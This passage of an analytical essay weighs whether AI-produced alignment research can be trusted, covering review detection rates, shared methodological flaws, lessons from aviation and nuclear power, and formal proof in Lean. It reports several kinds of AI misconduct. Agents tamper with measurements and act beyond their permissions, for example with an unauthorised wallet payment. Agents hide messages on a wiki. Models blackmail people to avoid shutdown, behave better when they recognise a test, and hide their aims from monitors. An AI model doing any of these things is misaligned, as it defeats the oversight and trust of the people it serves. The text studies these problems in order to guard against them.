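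Luo and colleagues tested how much this helps by having a language model judge whether research by the AI systems contained particular faults. The model was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for AI-generated research. Code seems to help with human research too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), several experts praised AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in a paper's code, and one thought this was the only way they had done better than the human reviewers.

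Reviewers need an agent's log to catch some faults. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that a score alone can't show whether an agent earned it or tampered with the measurement. The paper introduces a test in which AI monitors read an agent's full log and identify the commands where it cheated. Such logs are too long for most human reviewers to read, so AI will probably do much of this checking.

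## How many flawed papers would be accepted at scale

The calculation below combines the measured rates to estimate how many flawed papers would pass review among 1,000 imaginary submissions. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate on one set of safety papers. But it gives a rough idea of how good reviewers must be before anyone can rely on a large body of research they approved.

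### The flawed share of accepted papers

Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *s* and the false alarm rate *f*. Suppose that each flawed paper has one major error, and that the editor rejects every paper in which reviewers report a major error and accepts the rest. Reviewers miss 1 − *s* of the flawed papers, so the editor accepts *b*(1 − *s*) of all submissions by mistake. The editor also accepts the sound papers that escape a false alarm, which are (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) of all submissions. Therefore

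flawed share = *b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

If 300 of the 1,000 papers are flawed and the false alarm rate is 10%, the editor accepts 630 of the 700 sound papers, whatever the detection rate. Human reviewers caught about 27% of the errors in the BMJ's test papers, and strong AI reviewers caught around 70% in most other tests. Detection rates of 95% and 99% are close to the best AI scores on the BMJ papers.

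| Detection rate | Flawed papers accepted | Flawed share of accepted papers | Chance that 20 accepted papers are all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 219 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 90 | 12.5% | 7% |
| 95% | 15 | 2.3% | 62% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.5% | 91% |

At the human detection rate, review only lowers the share of papers that are flawed from 30% to 26%. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% cuts the number of flawed papers accepted by a factor of five, while raising it from 27% to 70% cuts that number by a factor of only 2.4.

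The base rate matters just as much. Earlier estimates for alignment papers ranged from 5% to 50%, which gives these flawed shares:

| Base rate | 27% detection | 70% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 26% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

A field of careful authors with ordinary human reviewers (4.1%) produces a more reliable literature than one where 30% of submissions are flawed and reviewers catch 70% of the flaws. Uncertainty about how often AI agents make major errors therefore affects the answer more than the difference between human reviewers and a typical strong AI reviewer.

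False alarms affect the flawed share of accepted papers least. If 30% of submitted papers are flawed and reviewers catch 70% of those, the share is 11% with no false alarms and 20% if reviewers wrongly fault half of the sound papers. The share rises because the editor rejects sound papers. If reviewers fault sound papers as often as flawed ones, the share stays at 30%, the same as without review.

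Someone can remove false alarms by checking each complaint. At 70% detection and a 10% false alarm rate, reviewers would report errors in 280 of the 1,000 papers, including 70 sound ones. Spending an hour on each of the 280 would take far less time than three human reviews of every paper. But nobody would recheck the 90 flawed papers in which reviewers reported no errors.

### Conclusions that need many papers

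Suppose that the conclusion of an overall safety assessment holds only if 20 accepted papers are all sound, and that their flaws are independent. The last column of the first table shows the chance that all 20 are sound, which is (1 − flawed share)²⁰. At 70% detection, most individual papers are sound, but there is only a 7% chance that all 20 are. Even at 99% detection, there is about a one in eleven chance that at least one is flawed.

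Requiring every paper to be sound is strict. The conclusion could instead depend on ten points, each supported by two papers, with one sound paper being enough for each point. At 70% detection, the chance that all ten points hold would then be 85%. That benefit largely disappears if the two papers supporting a point share a flaw.

The formula can also be turned round to find the detection rate needed to keep the flawed share at or below a tolerance *t*:

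*s* ≥ 1 − [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (1 − *f*)

With a 10% false alarm rate, this gives:

| Tolerance | 5% base rate | 30% base rate | 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of accepted papers flawed | 10% | 89% | 95% |
| At most 1% of accepted papers flawed | 83% | 98% | 99.1% |
| A 95% chance that 20 accepted papers are all sound | 95.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

A reader who wants a reliable guide to what to read next might tolerate flaws in 5% of accepted papers. If 30% of the papers reviewed are flawed, reviewers would have to catch 89% of those to meet that standard. Human reviewers fall far short of this, and so did the best AI reviewers in every test except the one on the BMJ papers and similar trials. A developer whose deployment decision needs all 20 papers to be sound would need a detection rate that no test has shown for anything like safety research.

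### Trying again after a rejection

Authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere. Suppose a flawed paper can have up to five independent reviews, each with a 70% chance of catching the error, and needs to pass only one. All five catch it with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so the paper gets through about 83% of the time. If all 1,000 papers could have up to five reviews, journals would eventually accept about 250 flawed papers and nearly all 700 sound ones. The flawed share would be 26%, the same as after a single review at the human detection rate. Keeping it at 5% would require each review to catch about 97% of flaws, instead of the 89% required with a single review.

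*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) uses the same reasoning in a model of competing journals. If each of *J* journals accepts a paper with probability *a*, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴶ, which approaches 1 as *J* grows. This does no harm in the paper's extreme case, where authors know exactly how good their work is and submitting is burdensome enough that only those with the best papers do it. But authors who don't know about an error have no reason not to submit, and AI makes each attempt easier.

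Instead of resubmitting the same paper, an AI agent could write five flawed papers that support the same false conclusion, and there would be an 83% chance that at least one passed review. Someone who read only the accepted paper would not know about the other four.

The 83% figure will be too high if authors fix the error after the first rejection, or if the reviews are not independent. If all five journals used a reviewer that always missed the same flaws, the chance of acceptance would stay at 30%. Journals can also accept fewer flawed papers by sharing reviews. Bergstrom and Gross mention journals that let a paper's first set of reviews go with it to the next journal, where the editor can see what earlier reviewers found.

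### Reviewer hours

More human reviewing would raise the detection rate, but conferences are already short of reviewers' time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 needed about 92,000 reviews. At an assumed two hours per review, that is 184,000 hours of expert time, or 92 years of full-time work. At six hours per review, it would be more than 550,000 hours.

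Suppose that NeurIPS wanted the 89% detection rate from the table. If each reviewer independently caught 27% of major errors, it would need seven reviewers per paper. At two hours per review, that is about 430,000 hours for the 2026 submissions. But if each reviewer also wrongly faulted 10% of sound papers, an editor who acted on every complaint would reject 52% of the sound papers. The flawed share of accepted papers would then be 9%, instead of 5% with no false alarms. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that relying on the same AI assessment would make reviewers' judgements more alike, in which case seven reviewers would catch less than 89% of major errors.

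The number of papers keeps growing. NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions in 2021. ICLR (2026) reports that its 2026 conference had 19,525 valid submissions, for which 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four per reviewer. Arbuzov and colleagues say that submissions for 2027 look set to exceed 60,000, and the same reviewers would then have to write about 13 each. Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and now limits each researcher to two submissions a month.

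Conferences can recruit more reviewers. AAAI (2026) nearly tripled its programme committee to cope with nearly 29,000 submissions, while the number of papers it reviewed only doubled. Finding experienced reviewers is harder. In its submission policies for 2027, ICLR says about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer.

Limiting submissions may not save much work. ICLR will let authors who are new to the major conferences submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule saved about 4% of reviewing hours, and the papers it blocked were about as good as those it let through. The researchers would rather have people rank short summaries first and fully review only the top 300 of every 1,000 papers. In their simulation, this took a little over half of today's reviewing hours.

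That plan is designed to choose papers that readers would rate highly, not to remove errors. The conference would accept 245 of the 300 finalists. If 30% of the finalists were flawed, reviewers who found every error would want to reject 90, but the conference could reject only 55 without leaving places empty. An AI check at the start would remove some flawed papers, although Arbuzov and colleagues had no measurements of how well it would work.

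AI reviewers can read papers much faster than people can. Verma notes that AAAI's system produced all its reviews in less than 24 hours. But the people who decide what to do about those reviews still have limited time.

### The review death spiral

The calculation so far has treated the base rate and the detection rate as fixed, but a surge in submissions could make both worse. Overworked reviewers make more mistakes, which gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so researchers submit more of them. Liu and Tan (2026) model this loop mathematically in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, building on Bergstrom and Gross's model.

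Each author in the model has one paper, with a quality between 0 and 1, and knows how good it is. Reviewers see that quality plus random noise. *S* is the share of authors who submit, and *K* is the share that reviewers can handle comfortably. When *S* exceeds *K*, the variance of the noise rises above its normal level σ₀²:

σ² = σ₀² × [1 + α × (*S*/*K* − 1)]

Liu and Tan set α, which controls how quickly overload adds noise, to 2. In their model, an author submits if the chance of acceptance times the value of acceptance is at least the cost of preparing the paper. Liu and Tan set the value at 1, so a cost of 0.20 means that authors submit when they have at least a 20% chance of being accepted. They then look for a value of *S* at which authors' expectations about the number of submissions are correct.

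Liu and Tan suppose that before AI, the cost was 0.20 and reviewers could handle 35% of all papers. In that case, 53% of authors submit, and the average accepted paper has a quality of 0.447. If AI writing tools cut the cost to 0.08 while reviewing barely changes, nearly everyone submits and the average quality of accepted papers falls to 0.346. The average for all papers is 0.286, so the papers that review selects are still better than average, but only slightly.

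Liu and Tan's equations give a steady rise in the share of authors who submit as the cost falls, although they describe this as a sudden collapse once adoption of AI writing tools reaches about 70%. Solving the equations for costs between the two, with the other pre-AI settings unchanged, gives about 63% of authors submitting at a cost of 0.18, 75% at 0.16, 88% at 0.14 and 98% at 0.12. This calculation assumes that the score needed for acceptance is set as if every author had submitted, an assumption that reproduces Liu and Tan's published results for all four of their scenarios. A gradual rise would at least give organisers time to respond. Bergstrom and Gross also doubt that the loop would continue until every author submits everything.

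The model's implications for remedies are uncertain too. Liu and Tan conclude that only more accurate reviews, not extra reviewing capacity, can reverse a collapse, so they consider AI reviewers necessary. But solving their equations for the scenario where papers take little effort to produce gives a different result. Doubling capacity lowers the share of authors who submit to about 92%, while halving the normal noise in reviews leaves it at about 99%. Neither change restores the earlier, lower share. The model supports the worry that easily produced papers lead to worse review, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers are the only solution.

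*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a lottery, which authors join voluntarily, that rejects some papers at random before review. If overload harms review badly enough, better decisions on the remaining papers more than make up for the good ones lost. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models reviewers who use AI to write plausible reports without reading carefully. In that model, reviewers' effort drops suddenly once AI is capable enough.

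None of these models tracks errors directly. But if overload cut the detection rate from 70% to 50% and weaker submissions raised the base rate of flawed papers from 30% to 40%, the flawed share of accepted papers would more than double, from 12.5% to 27%.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation's main assumption is that detection rates measured on planted errors also apply to real ones. If a reviewer that catches 95% of planted errors catches only 70% of real ones, the flawed share is 12.5% instead of 2.3%. The assumption may not hold, because language models wrote the errors in some of the tests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results could therefore overstate how many important errors AI reviewers would catch.

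A small group of errors that reviewers never catch would also limit how much better reviewing could help. Suppose that a tenth of flawed papers contain such an error, and that reviewers catch 95% of the rest. If 30% of submissions are flawed, 6.5% of accepted papers will be. Catching 99% of the rest lowers that share only to 4.9%, and even catching all of them leaves it at 4.5%. A test that included none of the errors reviewers never catch would show a large improvement, from 95% to 99%, even though the literature would be only slightly more reliable.

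The formula also assumes that reporting an error leads to rejection. Verma's team had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Newer models may be stricter, but a reviewer that lists a fatal flaw and still recommends acceptance may not stop the paper. Editors may also ignore a correct report. In a survey after AAAI-26, only about one in seven committee members and chairs said an AI review had changed their evaluation. If a reviewer detected 70% of errors and editors acted on half of those it reported, the effective rate would be 35% and the flawed share 24%.

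Real journals and conferences reject many papers for reasons other than errors. This doesn't change the share of accepted papers that are flawed if they reject sound and flawed papers equally often for those reasons. But if they prefer surprising results, and surprising results are more often wrong, that share will be higher than the formula predicts.

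## Whether later evidence would expose a wrong safety result

Science can tolerate weak peer review because later work exposes many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how science corrects itself, but argue that alignment research can't count on the same protection. Belief in the aether did little harm while it lasted, whereas a developer who believes a wrong safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

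### Measuring a stand-in

Nobody can safely give a very powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so researchers measure stand-ins. For example, they measure a model's answers on an honesty test, the behaviour of a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave, or signals from inside a model's network.

Other fields use stand-ins too. Doctors can trust high blood pressure as a warning of stroke because researchers followed many patients long enough to see who had one. AI researchers haven't watched a large number of very powerful systems to see which ones did serious harm, so they can't calculate how well an honesty test predicts that harm.

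Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not hold for people. Someone training an AI to be profitable can move between these extremes in stages. The AI could trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then try to raise the value of a company. Each stage is more informative and riskier than the last, but the developer can usually survive a bad result and try again. Griffin thinks alignment may have no such middle stages. If so, AI agents could make systems more capable faster than they make them safe, even if alignment is solvable.

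### Judging what a result means

Someone has to judge how much the stand-in reveals about the real thing. Bowkis and colleagues count this among their hard-to-supervise "fuzzy tasks". Experts tend to make the same mistakes on these tasks, so consulting more experts doesn't help. Another fuzzy task is combining many results into a single probability that a system is safe. A third is choosing what to study next, since a large body of sound work can still leave an important question unexamined.

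Routine work involves such judgements too. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situations, and how to interpret the responses. Readers of the paper may see only the number of bad responses. A commenter on Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* argues that these small decisions occur throughout the research process, so nobody can pick them out and check them separately.

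Bowkis and colleagues support the claim about flawed judgement mainly with cases from the history of science in which whole fields rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on fruitless ones. These cases show that experts can be wrong together, but not how often alignment researchers are wrong together. The forecasters who predicted whether social science findings would replicate were wrong about a quarter of the time, which is better than guessing. They were judging familiar kinds of experiment and could learn from earlier replications. Alignment researchers who predict how a much more capable system will behave have had far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. They probably do worse, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

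### Ten sound studies with a shared flaw

A calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter in a case like Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is safe, and all ten report "safe". A safe model always gets this result, and an unsafe one gets it a third of the time. Before the studies, the developer thought there was a 50% chance the model was unsafe.

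If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

P(unsafe) = 0.5 × (1/3)¹⁰ / [0.5 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1] ≈ 1 in 59,000

Suppose instead that all ten studies use the same method, and that there is a 10% chance that this method reports "safe" whatever the model is like. For example, it might look for unsafe plans in the model's written reasoning, when an unsafe model of this kind doesn't write them there. An unsafe model then passes all ten studies with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰, or almost exactly 0.1. If a model passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, which is more than 5,000 times the first answer.

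| Studies reporting "safe" | Chance the model is unsafe if the studies are independent | Chance if the shared method may be flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After the first five studies, repeating the method adds almost nothing, but using a different method would help much more. If the developer ran five studies with each of two methods, and each method had an independent 10% chance of being flawed in this way, the chance that the model was unsafe would fall to about 1.1%.

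Better reviewing of the ten papers would not change the 9%, because each paper correctly reports what its method found. The papers might also mention the assumption as a limitation. Navaie found that nine of ten alignment papers in a pilot sample discussed their limitations in some detail. But in a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie gave scores near zero for structured records of uncertainty and numerical estimates of the remaining risk. Someone who combines such papers would therefore have few numbers to put into the calculation, even when the papers discuss their limitations.

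The 10% chance of a shared flaw is invented, and a real developer would have to estimate it. At 1%, the answer falls to about 1%, and at 30% it rises to 23%. So the conclusion depends almost entirely on a judgement that can't be replaced by running more studies with the same method.

Studies can also share flaws because copies of one model did them. The reader commenting on Leike's post argues that human science is trustworthy largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relied on one model, or a few closely related ones, to do its research would lose much of that protection.

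Some shared assumptions are easy to identify, such as when two papers use the same technique to inspect a model's internal workings. Others become important only when something changes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every earlier paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

A developer could try to simplify the problem by basing the assessment on a few key papers. But if an AI agent chooses them, the developer has to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams engineers use to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Whoever draws one would have to state the known assumptions and put numbers on them, but couldn't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

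### Learning from current failures

Developers learn from the misbehaviour of current AI systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents acting without permission or against instructions. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI says that in response to such incidents it has strengthened its security, improved its grading of models' behaviour, and extended its monitoring.

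Failures can also expose a faulty safety test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this kind of correction will be missing.

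Leike thinks Anthropic's evidence shows its models' behaviour steadily improving. The company has one AI agent try to provoke a model into misbehaving while another model judges the result. Scores improved greatly over six months of 2025. Models had sometimes taken harmful actions on their own initiative, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, but Leike reports that this behaviour practically disappeared from the tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

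But feedback can arrive late. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases took place in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four it added in October all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. These delays are much shorter than those in psychology or medicine, where correction often takes years, but a developer can train and release a new model in a few months.

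The failures developers know about are the easiest to see. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. The agent that used the cryptocurrency wallet had first questioned whether it had permission. A model deliberately hiding its aims would leave fewer traces like this. OpenAI also has AI judges look for misbehaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsens. This can reveal problems nobody predicted, but a user whom the model has misled may have no reason to be upset.

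Checks meant to expose failures can be faulty too. In the hospital data case, an AI grader did not consistently mark the agent's behaviour as a problem, and in another case a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) collected 24 incidents from public sources and two that companies shared anonymously, but the public accounts often contained too little detail to judge the incidents easily.

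Training on human feedback can hide problems as well as fix them, so even a successful correction can remove warning signs. Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, compares this to a software executive's pay scheme that discourages error messages. When a model's test scores improve, it may have become safer, learned to avoid whatever the test detects, or done some of both. Anthropic looked for one form of this problem, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test. It found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the final model recognised them less and misbehaved less. Leike concludes that recognising tests had a small effect compared with the overall improvement.

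### Small steps between models

People who expect gradual progress think each new model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so mistakes will show up while they are still manageable. The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn. Garriga-Alonso doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because training is expensive, models improve fairly slowly as they train, and progress so far has been smooth. A reader replying to Griffin adds that developers now release models more often, which narrows the gaps between them.

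Leike's plan for an AI researcher that works on aligning its successors also depends on small steps. He expects people to be able to read and understand the first such researcher's work, since the AI would be only about as good as they are. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also expects progress to come through repeated experiments. It counts as good news that models show little sign of serious scheming or of working together against people, because developers can then use models to monitor other models. But all the evidence from such monitoring depends on that remaining true, much as the ten studies depended on one method.

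Smaller steps between models make the current model a better guide to the next one, but they also require more assessments, each of which could be wrong. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each agent helps to show that its successor isn't scheming. If each of 20 assessments had an independent 2% chance of containing a dangerous mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 33%.

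That figure assumes that nobody corrects a mistake once it is made. If the next model usually reveals a mistake by failing in some minor way, taking small steps protects well. If a model behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly, small steps help much less, because a gradual rise in capability could produce a sudden change in behaviour.

Leike accepts that the hardest part lies ahead. Researchers are still working in what Leike calls "easy mode", since they can read and understand what their models produce. When they no longer can, they will be trying to improve scores on tests that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Leike calls this an unsolved problem, and reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But Leike doubts that the problem will prevent automation, because researchers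 have found ways to measure progress in several parts of alignment research. These measures can at most reduce the number of judgements people have to make, and someone still has to decide whether a good score means that a system is safe.

### How aviation and nuclear power manage

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can't wait for disasters to reveal their mistakes either. Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is too strict to check by testing. Even 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop would take 114 years to complete a billion hours. So regulators have to rely on calculations, models and tests of parts before a new design carries passengers.

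The sociologist John Downer doubts that this alone can work. His *Rational Accidents* argues that undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessments because tests and models have inherent limits. In principle, the reliability that society demands of its most dangerous technologies should be unachievable, yet civil aviation has come remarkably close. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the 1988 accident on Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its fuselage, to argue that some failures are unavoidable even when engineers do their jobs well.

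Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, so even rare faults appear somewhere, often without killing anyone. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes how flight safety investigators study such incidents and draw lessons from them, and how the risks of commercial flight have fallen decade after decade.

Nuclear engineers have far fewer reactors to learn from, and can tolerate far fewer serious failures. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2021) studied the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's contested approval of the AP1000 reactor. They found that assessments of catastrophic accidents rest on surprisingly different foundations from most engineering knowledge, and in their subtitle they call such assessments fundamentally implausible.

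A flawed method affects every study that uses it, just as a single cause can disable an aircraft engine and all its backups. If each of four engines independently failed on one flight in 10,000, all four would fail on only one flight in 10¹⁶. But in June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia, and the ash stopped all four engines. The crew managed to restart engines and land. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that ambiguities in regulators' reasoning about backups lead to imperfect predictions of how much backups help.

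Navaie recommends that alignment researchers borrow from nuclear regulation, which requires several layers of protection, repeated checks on the assumptions behind a safety case, and an explicit analysis of uncertainty. These practices would help with the ten studies by making the 10% visible and encouraging the developer to look for a second method. But new AI models may fail in new ways. A scheming AI, unlike a reactor, might also behave better because it is being inspected, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a reactor.

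The comparison suggests that alignment resembles aviation in some respects and nuclear power in others. Agents ignore instructions or cheat on tasks often enough, and usually with little enough harm, that developers can learn from these failures as airlines learn from near misses. But a model that would try to escape human control only when it could succeed might produce no near misses to learn from.

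### Where later evidence corrects mistakes

Correction therefore works for some alignment research and may fail for the rest, depending on whether a mistake would have observable effects and whether people would see them before it did serious harm.

| Kind of research | What would expose a mistake | Would it come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and code that must meet a clear specification | Checking the proof or running the code | Usually |
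| Ways to reduce a known kind of misbehaviour | New tests and ordinary use | Usually, if people can recognise the misbehaviour |
| Tools for detecting hidden aims | Trials on models trained to have hidden aims | Only in part, since other models may hide their aims differently |
| Predictions about a more capable model | The behaviour of that model | Only if its early failures are minor and visible |
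| Overall safety assessments for a dangerous system | What the system does after deployment | Perhaps too late |

Correction works well for much of the experimental research that Carlsmith regards as ordinary science, such as using public benchmarks to reduce known alignment failures. Anthropic contrasts this work with harder tasks that have no comparable measure, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. A method can still do well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere, but other researchers can discover this by running it on new data, as Wen's team did.

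A single paper can contain both a claim that later evidence will correct if it is wrong and one that it won't. "This training method reduced deception on three benchmarks" is an experimental result, and if it is wrong, another team can discover this within weeks. "The next model trained this way will not deceive its developers" is a prediction that the same experiments can't settle. If reviewers approve the paper without separating the two claims, a developer may assume the prediction is as easy to correct as the result.

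## Checks that do not depend on a reader noticing the error

Reviewers can only report errors they notice, but other checks avoid this limit. A computer can test every step of a proof or recalculate a paper's statistics, another team can run the experiment again, and an editor can approve a study's design before anyone knows the results. These checks catch some errors far more reliably than readers do, but most don't show whether a correct result supports the conclusions drawn from it.

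### Formal proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language so precise that a computer can check each step against the rules of logic. Most mathematicians who use one choose Lean. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

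On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

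Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

People needed mathematical judgement only for the two-line statement. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. A specialist can compare this and the definitions behind it with a textbook, and let the computer check the 17 million lines.

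Once a formal proof exists, checking it takes little computation. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the fastest checker took less than four minutes on 64 processor threads and about 50 GB of memory. Writing the proof used to take most of the effort. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers.

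### What a checked proof leaves open

The formal statement may not be what the paper claims to prove. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim is more dangerous when it is true and easy to prove. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes how an AI translating "3/2 = 1.5" could leave out the type of number. Lean would then use whole-number division, and the AI could end up proving that 3/2 = 1.

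OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it stated the main theorem.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. *Lean Atlas* introduces a tool that picks out the definitions that can affect a theorem's meaning, so people know which parts to read.

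A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a paper into Lean can change the argument until it works. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem is still true, but anyone who reuses the paper's reasoning is relying on an argument that nobody has checked.

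A proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An independent checker, nanoda, would normally have caught the error, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report.

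De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a stronger remedy, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the software used to build the checker could still contain bugs. Breitner, who created this checker, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Checking a proof with several up-to-date programs now leaves very little room for this kind of error.

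### How much alignment research can become a theorem

Some alignment theory is already formalized in Lean. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, from Google DeepMind, proves a theorem about debate, a method for supervising AI. The formal proof covers whether the method gives the right answer, but not how much memory it needs, and it counts only part of the running time. Anyone relying on the claims about memory or total running time still has to check them in the original paper.

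Most safety papers don't centre on a theorem. Silva found that 94% of them rely on automated metrics. A proof assistant can't confirm that a score on an honesty test predicts honesty elsewhere. Researchers could ask an agent to prove that its code meets a specification, which would catch some bugs, but they would still have to decide what the code should measure.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious proposal, which is to prove things about AI systems themselves. Their approach needs a formal description of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI will stay safe in that model. They consider the main alternatives to this approach inadequate. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the idea to the physical models engineers use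 to estimate whether a bridge will hold, but notes that it goes much further because it promises proofs.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that formal verification only replaces one problem with another, because someone then has to show that the model of the world is accurate. One proposal would have DNA synthesis machines prove that the DNA they make is harmless to people, but biologists don't understand the human body nearly well enough to write down what "harmless" means.

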